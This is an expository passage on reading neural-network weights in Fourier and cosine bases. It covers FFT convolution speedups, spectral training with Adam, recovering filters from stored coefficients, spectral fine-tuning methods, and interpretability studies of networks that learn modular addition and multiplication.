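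At first, reducing the number of operations with the FFT did not save as much time as it should have. Fu, Kumbong and colleagues (2023) give two reasons in *FlashFFTConv*. First, standard FFT code hardly uses the GPU's special units for multiplying matrices, which on Nvidia's H100 are about 15 times as fast as the units for general arithmetic. Second, long sequences don't fit in the GPU's small, fast memory, so the GPU writes the results of each FFT step to slower memory and reads them back.

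FlashFFTConv arranges the sequence as a grid, transforms the columns by multiplying them by a small Fourier matrix, adjusts the phases, and transforms the rows in the same way. With a two-way split, the operation count grows as N^1.5, faster than the standard FFT's N log N, but nearly all of the operations run on the hardware's matrix units, and more of the data stays in fast memory. FlashFFTConv ran up to 7.93 times as fast as FFT convolution in PyTorch.

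Fu and colleagues also set some of a trained filter's Fourier coefficients to zero, which made existing models faster without lowering their quality. This resembles the truncation of cosine coefficients in 3×3 kernels. But the zeros have to fall in patterns that let the hardware skip whole blocks of computation, so the result is stronger evidence that long filters have unneeded coefficients than it is about which frequencies matter.

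*Native Multi-Dimensional Subquadratic Operators via Input Dependent Long Convolutions* (2026) extends the approach to images with HyenaND, which applies filters as large as the whole input to sequences, images and volumes. Padding doubles each axis, so an image takes up about four times its original space and a volume about eight times. Merging the steps of the convolution into fewer GPU programs made it six times as fast for sequences of up to about 16,000 elements, and two to four times as fast for longer ones. In two dimensions, the forward pass became more than five times as fast.

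Like the figure of 7.93, these compare one FFT implementation with another, so they don't show how much faster the FFT is than sliding. The software doesn't use the FFT for filters of up to 128 weights in a row, which suggests that sliding may be faster at those sizes.

The time a model spends on other operations limits any further gains from speeding up convolution. According to *Enabling Long FFT Convolutions on Memory-Constrained FPGAs via Chunking* (2026), FFT convolution took 27% of a Hyena block's running time on a GPU for the shortest sequences tested and 35% for the longest. Even an instant convolution would make the block at most about 1.5 times as fast.

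Smaller models can also have long filters. In one network that classifies sleep stages from brain recordings, a single layer with kernels 1,280 weights long accounts for over half of the model's operations. *FPGA Acceleration of CNN-BiLSTM for EEG-Based Sleep Staging* (2026) computes this layer with a large FFT on a programmable chip. Winograd's method would have to cut each kernel into many small pieces and recombine the results. Because the layer has a stride greater than one, the design also splits the convolution into parts to avoid computing outputs that it would discard.

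### Training the coefficients of ordinary filters

Rippel, Snoek and Adams (2015), in *Spectral Representations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, used Fourier coefficients for a different purpose. Their networks have ordinary 3×3 or 5×5 filters, but training adjusts each filter's complex Fourier coefficients instead of its weights. Before each convolution, an inverse transform turns the coefficients into a small grid of real weights, which the layer slides over its input as usual. The network can represent exactly the same filters as before, but training takes a different path through them.

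They started both versions of each network from the same filters and trained them with Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent. Then they recorded how many epochs the Fourier version needed to match the ordinary version's final error. These are the factors by which it was faster:

| Network | 3×3 filters | 5×5 filters |
|---|---|---|
| Generic design | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| Deeper design | 2.2 | 4.8 |
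| Design with spectral pooling | 2.4 | 4.8 |

(Spectral pooling shrinks an array by discarding its highest Fourier frequencies.) The gain at 3×3 surprised Rippel and colleagues, who had expected filters this small to have little spatial structure to exploit. It is less surprising given that trained 3×3 kernels often resemble the Fourier patterns of a three-weight row, which are a constant, a slope and a stripe when the origin is centred.

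Fewer epochs save time only if each epoch takes about as long as before. Rippel and colleagues add one small inverse transform per filter, which takes little compute. The harmonic networks of Ulicny and colleagues filter the input with each cosine pattern separately. They took longer to run than ordinary networks, and one needed almost three times the memory.

### Why Adam depends on the basis

Plain gradient descent would have produced the same filters whether it trained the weights directly or their Fourier coefficients, as Rippel and colleagues point out. The same is true of orthonormal cosine coefficients. If the weights are k = Bc, where c holds the trained coefficients and the columns of B are the basis patterns, a gradient descent step on c with learning rate η changes the weights by −ηBBᵀg, where g is the gradient with respect to the weights. For an orthonormal basis, BBᵀ is the identity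 matrix, so the change is −ηg, the same as when training the weights directly.

Rippel and colleagues claim that this holds for any invertible linear transformation, which is too broad. The unscaled cosine transform is also invertible, but its longer patterns are learned faster.

Software often stores only one Fourier coefficient from each conjugate pair, so that coefficient contributes to the kernel twice. Unless the code multiplies the stored coefficients by the right factor, plain gradient descent changes the paired frequencies twice as fast as the constant component. A comparison between Fourier and ordinary training should first check that plain gradient descent gives the same kernels in both.

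Adam behaves differently even in an orthonormal basis. For each parameter, it keeps running averages of the gradient and of the squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. On the first step, every parameter therefore moves by about the learning rate, however large or small its gradient.

A kernel of two weights is enough to show the effect. Suppose that the gradient is (3, 1).

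- Plain gradient descent changes the weights by −η(3, 1) in any orthonormal basis.
- Adam, applied to the weights, changes them by −η(1, 1).
- Adam, applied to the coefficients of the sum pattern (1, 1)/√2 and the difference pattern (−1, 1)/√2, sees gradients of 2.83 and −1.41. It changes the coefficients by −η and +η, and so it changes the weights by −η(1.41, 0).

The same gradient moves both weights equally in one basis and only the first weight in the other. Both steps have the same length, so the choice of basis changes only the direction in which the kernel moves.

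Rippel and colleagues attribute the faster training to sparsity. A typical filter has one orientation and one scale, so a few Fourier coefficients describe most of it, and they observed that Adam made substantial changes to far fewer parameters in the Fourier version. Sparsity can't be the whole explanation, because Adam cancels differences in scale, so a small gradient that always has the same sign produces steps as long as a large one does. Adam takes short steps where the gradient keeps changing sign, so a basis helps if it separates directions with a steady gradient from directions where the gradient is mostly noise. Fourier patterns may well do this for image filters, but counting small updates does not show that they do.

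Rippel and colleagues do not report a simple control, which is to train kernels in several random orthonormal bases. A random basis also changes Adam's updates, but it does not favour any frequency. If these kernels converged as slowly as ordinary ones, the speedup would be due to the Fourier patterns themselves.

### Why full-size coefficients hide a filter's shape

The nine Fourier coefficients of a 3×3 filter are fairly easy to read once the origin is centred, but reading gets harder when a layer stores one coefficient for every frequency of the whole input.

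A 3×3 kernel padded to 64×64 has 4,096 complex coefficients. Removing the duplicates in conjugate pairs leaves 4,096 real numbers, all determined by the kernel's nine weights. For the Sobel kernel, the largest conjugate pair holds 0.26% of the energy, whereas the largest cosine coefficient at 3×3 holds 88.9%. The plotted Fourier spectrum is a smooth pair of hills that peak at 1/4 cycle per pixel. It shows which waves the kernel passes, but the three columns of weights are not recognizable in it.

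Information about the weights' position is spread even more widely, because position affects only the phases. On this grid, a shift of one pixel to the right changes each phase by 5.6° times the coefficient's horizontal index. To locate the weights from the coefficients alone, a reader would have to track how the phase changes from one frequency to the next across the whole array.

Editing works just as poorly, because changing one weight alters all 4,096 coefficients, and changing one conjugate pair of coefficients adds a wave that covers the entire 64×64 grid. Rippel and colleagues describe this as perfect locality in frequency and none in space, and suggest wavelets, which are waves of limited extent, as a compromise.

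If training adjusts the 4,096 numbers freely, they are no longer computed from nine weights. The filter can be a small edge detector, a pattern that fills the image, or several separate spots, and a plot of the numbers' magnitudes may not show which. Frija-Altarac's remark that Fourier methods reveal little about filter geometry fairly describes these stored numbers, but it doesn't apply to the filter itself, which an inverse transform recovers completely.

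### Recovering the filter

The first thing to establish is what the layer stores. Many layers that use the FFT keep ordinary weights and transform them only to compute the convolution, in which case the weights can be read directly. If the layer stores Fourier coefficients, the procedure for a 64×64 filter is:

1. Take the inverse transform with the same function as the network. For coefficients stored without their conjugate partners, that is usually `np.fft.irfft2(F, s=(64, 64))` in NumPy. For a full set, use `np.fft.ifft2(F)` and check that the imaginary parts are negligible.
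2. Move the origin to the middle with `np.fft.fftshift`. Without this step, a small filter appears in pieces at the four corners.
3. Slide a small window, such as 7×7, over all positions, letting it wrap around the edges. Find the position where the window contains the most energy, and divide that energy by the filter's total.
4. Plot the whole filter.
5. If the window has nearly all of the energy, cut it out and compute its cosine coefficients as for any other kernel.
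6. Set everything outside the window to zero and measure the network's accuracy again.

Taking the complex conjugate of every coefficient before step 1 matches the orientation of kernels from a library that slides them unflipped. Feeding the layer an image that is zero except for one pixel checks all the conventions at once. The output is the filter, placed around that pixel.

The result of step 3 should be compared with that for a random filter. A fixed 7×7 window contains 49/4,096, or 1.2%, of a random filter's energy, and searching for the best position raises this to about 2%. A share of 30% would therefore be a strong concentration, though most of the filter's energy would still lie outside the window.

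Step 6 is necessary because many weak weights can add up to a strong frequency response. Suppose a 3×3 window has 95% of a filter's energy, and the remaining 5% is a faint wave spread over the whole 64×64 grid. If the total energy is 1, the weights in the window, which look like a kernel, can produce a frequency response of at most 2.9. The wave looks like background noise, but its response at its own frequency is about 10, more than three times as strong.

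### Filters as large as the image

Global filter networks, which Rao and colleagues introduced in 2021, store their filters as Fourier coefficients. Each layer takes the Fourier transform of its input, multiplies every channel by a trained array of complex numbers, and transforms back. This is equivalent to convolving each channel with a kernel of the same size, with opposite edges joined. For a 14×14 channel, the usual layout, which omits conjugate partners, has 14×8 complex coefficients, or 224 real numbers, but the resulting kernel has only 196 weights. The inverse transform discards the excess, so two layers can store different coefficients and apply the same filter. Comparing the recovered kernels avoids this problem.

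Grabinski and colleagues used the inverse transform to study how large filters need to be. They trained a small network to produce a filter's Fourier coefficient at any given frequency, so that the filter could be as large as the input without needing more parameters. Although the trained filters could have filled the whole array, transforming them back showed that most were well localised and fairly small, which would not have been obvious from the coefficients alone.

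HyenaND has equally large filters but defines them in space. A small network takes a position and returns the weight there, and a bell-shaped window with a trained width fades the weights towards the edges. The FFT only applies the finished filter. The analyst can evaluate the weights on a grid and plot them, and the window's trained width alone gives an upper limit on the filter's extent. The two designs run at about the same speed, so speed is not a reason to choose the less readable one.

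Even the recovered filters would explain only part of what the network does in *Wide-Field, High-Resolution Reconstruction in Computational Multi-Aperture Miniscope Using a Fourier Neural Network* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2024). The paper describes a miniature fluorescence microscope with a 3×3 array of tiny lenses over one sensor. The lenses form nine overlapping images, and each lens blurs the edges of its view differently. The network has to combine these images into a single sharp picture.

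The method multiplies the Fourier transform of the 12-megapixel recording by nine trained complex filters and transforms the results back into nine images. A convolutional network with only about 180,000 parameters then merges these images. Small kernels would not work well in the first step, because light from one point lands on widely separated parts of the sensor and the filters have to bring it together.

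Conjugate symmetry halves the number of parameters compared with training in the spatial domain, as Yang and colleagues say, but only if each complex coefficient counts as one parameter.

To explain the trained network, Yang and colleagues chose a point in the reconstructed picture and calculated which pixels of the recording most influenced it, rather than reading the network's coefficients. The resulting map closely matched the pattern of light that the lenses produce from a single glowing point at the same position, and it changed across the field of view as that pattern did.

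An inverse transform of the nine filters could not have shown this change. Multiplying Fourier coefficients applies the same filter everywhere in the image, so the differences between positions must come from how the later network merges the nine results. The window test would also mislead here, because a filter that gathers light from nine distant spots would look diffuse in any single small window.

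### What the modes of a Fourier neural operator show

Fourier neural operators, which Li and colleagues proposed in 2020, learn to solve differential equations such as those for fluid flow. Each layer takes the Fourier transform of its input and keeps only the lowest frequencies, called modes. At each of these modes, it multiplies the list of channel values by a trained complex matrix. It then transforms back, adds the layer's input multiplied at each point by a second matrix, and applies a nonlinear function.

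The singular values of the trained matrix for a mode are the factors by which the Fourier branch can scale a wave of that frequency, as in an ordinary convolutional layer. An analyst can use them to see which retained modes the branch amplifies and which it nearly removes.

The designer chose the cutoff before training, so it isn't a finding about what the network learned. The network can still use fine detail, because the second copy of the input bypasses the cutoff with all its frequencies and the nonlinear function creates new ones. A mode number counts cycles across the whole domain, so mode 12 is 12/64 cycle per pixel on a grid 64 pixels wide and 12/128 on a grid with 128 pixels across the same domain.

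Transforming the retained coefficients back gives the spatial filter, but the cutoff affects its shape. In one dimension, suppose that a layer on a 64-pixel grid keeps modes 0 to 12 and their conjugates unchanged. Its filter would be a single weight without the cutoff, but the cutoff makes it ripple across the whole grid, with about 10% of its energy outside the central five weights. Before interpreting ripples in a recovered filter, the analyst should therefore compare them with those of a filter that has the same cutoff and weights all retained modes equally.

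## Weights over cyclic inputs, where the Fourier basis is the readable one

The cosine transform suits an image kernel because the weights have a natural order and the kernel's two ends are unrelated. The Fourier transform more simply describes weights that lie on a ring, where the last weight is next to the first. When weights have no natural order, neither transform gives a meaningful frequency.

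### The axis needs an order

In a dense layer, every input connects to every neuron, and the numbering of the neurons is arbitrary. Suppose the weights from one input to four neurons are (1, 1, −1, −1). The lowest cosine component above the constant has 85.4% of the energy and the highest has 14.6%. Swapping the second and third neurons gives (1, −1, 1, −1), and the two shares change places. In the Fourier transform, all the energy moves from 1/4 to 1/2 cycle per neuron. If the matching weights in the next layer swap places too, the network computes the same function as before.

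Before reading a frequency along any axis, an analyst should be able to explain why adjacent positions belong next to each other. The rows and columns of an image kernel meet this condition, but its channels do not. A network's inputs can meet it even in a dense layer, because the data determine what each input represents.

### Frequencies in fine-tuning

Some methods for fine-tuning a model with few trained parameters use Fourier or cosine patterns on axes without a natural order. *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning with Discrete Fourier Transform* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) treats the change to a weight matrix as if it were an image. Its method, FourierFT, picks frequencies at random and trains only their coefficients. On the language model LLaMA2-7B, FourierFT trained 64,000 parameters, compared with 33.5 million for LoRA, a standard method that writes each change as a product of two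 thin matrices. On one test of written answers, the two methods scored about the same (5.18 out of 10 for FourierFT and 5.20 for LoRA). On another, FourierFT scored slightly higher (7.49 compared with 7.35).

This shows that a few numbers can be enough for fine-tuning, but not that the weight changes consist of waves. Du, Min and colleagues (2025) found in *Location-Aware Cosine Adaptation for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* that the changes in a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B looked much like independent, normally distributed noise. They proved that, for such noise, the best individually chosen Fourier coefficients reconstruct the matrix as well on average as the best cosine coefficients.

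Any other orthonormal basis of real patterns would work just as well, because this kind of noise has the same distribution in all of them. The cosine version, LoCA, has the practical advantage of real coefficients, which avoids having to choose between a real and an imaginary part.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *S2FT*, measured the weight changes in a fine-tuned vision transformer and found a nearly uniform spectrum. They needed over 90% of the coefficients to bring the reconstruction error below 10%. They then reordered the rows and columns so that similar ones became neighbours, which concentrated the energy at low frequencies. Those low frequencies come from the sorting, which would add some low-frequency energy even to a matrix of random numbers.

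One result suggests that frequency might matter. When Gao and colleagues replaced the Fourier basis with a general orthogonal basis, the score of RoBERTa Base, a smaller language model, fell from 79.1 to 75.6 on one task and from 63.8 to 60.0 on another. They suggest that the Fourier basis captures spectral information in the weight change.

But the bases also differ in how many products of a row pattern and a column pattern each coefficient adds. Each FourierFT coefficient adds a wave cos(a + b), which is a sum of two such products, while each coefficient in the other basis adds only one. A cleaner control would keep the Fourier patterns but shuffle their rows and columns in one fixed random order, which would scramble the frequencies and leave everything else the same.

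### A sine wave on a ring

The wave sin(2πx/8) on a ring of eight weights has the values 0, 0.71, 1, 0.71, 0, −0.71, −1 and −0.71. All its energy is in one Fourier pair. The cosine transform spreads it out:

| Cosine index | Share of energy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64.0% |
| 2 | 14.6% |
| 3 | 20.5% |
| 5 | 0.8% |
| 7 | 0.04% |

The cosine pattern at index 2 has the wave's true frequency, 1/8 cycle per weight, but accounts for only 14.6% of the wave's energy because its crests don't line up with the wave's.

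Rotating the wave by one place to the right raises the share at index 2 to 85.4%. A ring has no first weight, so the rotation shouldn't change the reading, and in the Fourier transform it changes only the phase.

### Reading addition from an embedding

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a one-layer transformer trained to add two numbers modulo 113. The inputs lie on a ring because sums start again from 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network receives each number as a separate symbol, with no indication that 5 is next to 6, so it can learn the circular order only from the answers in the training data.

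They analyzed the embedding, a table of 128 trained weights for each number, as follows:

1. Write the embedding as a matrix with one row for each of the 113 numbers.
2. Transform every column along the number axis, using a constant, 56 cosines and 56 sines. These real pairs avoid complex notation.
3. For each pattern, take the square root of the sum of its 128 squared coefficients. The result doesn't depend on the order of the columns, which is arbitrary.
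4. Compare the 56 frequencies.

Only six frequencies had a substantial size, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 cycles per 113 numbers.

These frequencies led them to the network's method of addition. For the inputs a and b and a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The embedding supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). The attention layer and the dense layer after it combine them according to the identities

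cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

The output layer then scores each possible answer c by

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

and adds up the scores from the five frequencies. The correct answer gets the highest possible score, 1, from each of them. Sums wrap around correctly because every wave completes a whole number of cycles in 113 steps.

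A single frequency would separate the answers poorly. At frequency 14, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn of 113. With all five frequencies weighted equally, the same wrong answer scores only 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct answer.

Measurements later in the network agree with this account. For each key frequency, Nanda and colleagues found the two directions in the dense layer's activity that the output layer uses as a cosine and a sine. The predicted waves in a + b explained between 93% and 98% of the variance along these ten directions. For 433 of the layer's 512 neurons, a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance.

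### Removing frequencies

To test the account, they transformed the network's output scores along both input axes and set chosen frequencies to zero. Removing any of the five key frequencies greatly raised the loss, the error measure that training minimises, but removing any other frequency did not raise it.

Keeping only the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸. The network was already almost perfect, so this improvement has little practical value, but it suggests that the other frequencies contributed only noise.

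A second test changed the dense layer's activity instead of the output. Keeping only the ten directions halved the loss. Removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving every answer the same probability.

This is much stronger evidence than truncating image kernels gave, because the addition network improved without any retraining, while VGG16 needed fine-tuning to recover.

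Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, found the same method in a recurrent network, which reads its inputs one at a time and updates an internal state. The network used six frequencies for addition modulo 113. Twelve singular components of the output matrix were enough to keep full accuracy. They came in six pairs, each dominated by one frequency, because each frequency needs a cosine and a sine. The embedding also needed twelve components, but its individual components mixed several frequencies.

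Removing any one frequency left the recurrent network's accuracy at 99.4% or higher. Removing them cumulatively had a very different effect:

| Frequencies removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 47 | 100% |
| 47 and 29 | 100% |
| 47, 29 and 54 | 87.3% |
| 47, 29, 54 and 6 | 28.3% |
| All but 20 | 6.2% |
| All six | 0.9% |

The final figure is chance level for 113 possible answers. An analyst who removed one frequency at a time and looked only at accuracy would wrongly conclude that none of the frequencies mattered. Loss is more sensitive because it rises when the network assigns less probability to the correct answer, even if that answer still has the highest probability.

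### Multiplication needs a different order

Inputs can have a meaningful order other than the obvious one. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) trained the same kind of transformer to multiply modulo 113. Earlier researchers had found that multiplication networks use all frequencies, which suggested a more complicated method than the one for addition.

Nguyen reordered the numbers by powers of 3 modulo 113, as 1, 3, 9, 27, 81, 17 and so on. This sequence passes through every number from 1 to 112 before it repeats, and multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. For example, 9 × 27 = 3² × 3³ = 3⁵, which is 243, or 17 modulo 113.

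The same trained weights gave these two readings:

| Measure | Ordinary order | Order by powers of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the spectrum (0 is even, 1 is concentrated) | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Key frequencies | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

This order comes from the task, whereas S2FT searches for a smooth arrangement of the weights. The choice of 3 is arbitrary, because any of the 47 other numbers whose powers pass through the whole range would give the same peaks under different frequency numbers.

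Some tasks have no input order that makes the spectrum simple. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (Xu, 2026) examined the main directions in which training changed a transformer's weights. Xu moved the weights slightly in each direction and recorded which pairs of inputs were most sensitive to the change. For addition, the sensitivity followed a single dominant frequency. For multiplication, this held only when the numbers were ordered by their exponents. Subtraction needed about three frequencies, and no simple Fourier basis worked for x² + y². The directions were spread almost evenly over the attention heads, so the pattern was visible only along the input axis.

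### How training selects frequencies

Modular addition does not favour low frequencies. Doubling every label modulo 113 leaves all the sums correct, because 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), but it turns frequency 14 into frequency 7. Similar relabellings can turn any of the 56 frequencies into any other. The frequencies are therefore equivalent for this task, so which ones a network learns must depend on something else, such as the random initial weights or the random selection of training examples.

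In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the Fourier basis to analyze a two-layer network with 512 neurons, trained on addition modulo 23. Each neuron ended up with one frequency, and together the neurons covered all eleven nonzero frequencies. A network can therefore have a broad spectrum overall even when each neuron's spectrum is concentrated.

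They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the frequencies within a neuron compete. The winner is the one that starts with the best combination of large magnitude and well-aligned phases. A neuron that squares its input shows what alignment means. If its input weights are cos(wa + φ) and cos(wb + φ), squaring their sum produces the term cos(w(a + b) + 2φ). Multiplying this by the output weight cos(wc + ψ) gives

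½ cos(w(a + b − c) + 2φ − ψ),

plus a term that depends on a + b + c. The displayed term peaks at the correct answer when ψ = 2φ, which is the relation that He and colleagues found in trained neurons. The unwanted terms cancel across neurons with evenly spread phases. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the corresponding result for networks with separate weights for each input, where the output phase equals the sum of the two input phases.

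This analysis starts by writing the weights in the Fourier basis. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead derives the basis from the training data. Adding a fixed first number x shifts the second number x places around the ring. These shifts are circulant matrices, so they all have the Fourier waves as eigenvectors.

While the weights are small, each frequency in a neuron evolves almost independently of the others. The neuron has three coefficients at each frequency, one for each input and one for the output, and each coefficient grows in proportion to the product of the other two. Weight decay counteracts this growth by shrinking all weights, so coefficients that start too small shrink toward zero.

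In experiments where a tenth of the training examples had random labels, a network trained without weight decay memorised the whole training set and failed on new sums. A decay of 0.0001 let it generalise, but 0.001 prevented it from learning.

The useful frequencies can form long before they improve performance on new examples. In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, they developed between about epochs 1,400 and 9,400, while the test loss stayed high. It fell only afterwards, as weight decay removed what the network had memorised.

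### Why invariance can produce Fourier patterns

Marchetti and colleagues offer a more general explanation for Fourier patterns in trained weights. They prove that, under certain conditions, a network whose output stays the same under a group of transformations must have the harmonics of that group as its weights. For rotations of a ring of N positions, the harmonics are the ordinary Fourier waves, and the main argument is short:

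1. Rotating the input has the same effect as rotating every neuron's weights the other way.
2. The output doesn't change, so the rotated weights compute the same function as the original ones.
3. The theorem assumes that two sets of weights with equal lengths and the same function can differ only by a phase factor for each neuron. One step of rotation therefore multiplies a neuron's weights by some e^(iα).
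4. After N steps the weights return to their starting values, so α must be 2πk/N for a whole number k. The weights are a Fourier wave of frequency k.

If the neurons' weights are also orthogonal and suitably scaled, together they form the full Fourier transform, up to a phase for each neuron. The theorem extends to groups in which the order of transformations matters, with matrices in place of the phase factors. Marchetti and colleagues also show that the group's multiplication table can be recovered from the weights when the invariance and orthogonality are only approximate.

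The theorem doesn't directly cover the addition networks. They have real weights, and their answer has to change when one of the inputs changes.

Step 3 is also a strong assumption, because it rules out networks in which a rotation turns one neuron into another. Such a network can still be invariant to rotation. For example, a network could have eight ReLU neurons that each read a different position on a ring of eight, and add up their outputs. The total is the same after any rotation, but each neuron's weights are a single 1 and seven zeros. A convolutional layer followed by averaging over all positions works the same way, so invariance to shifts gives no reason to expect whole Fourier waves in its kernels.
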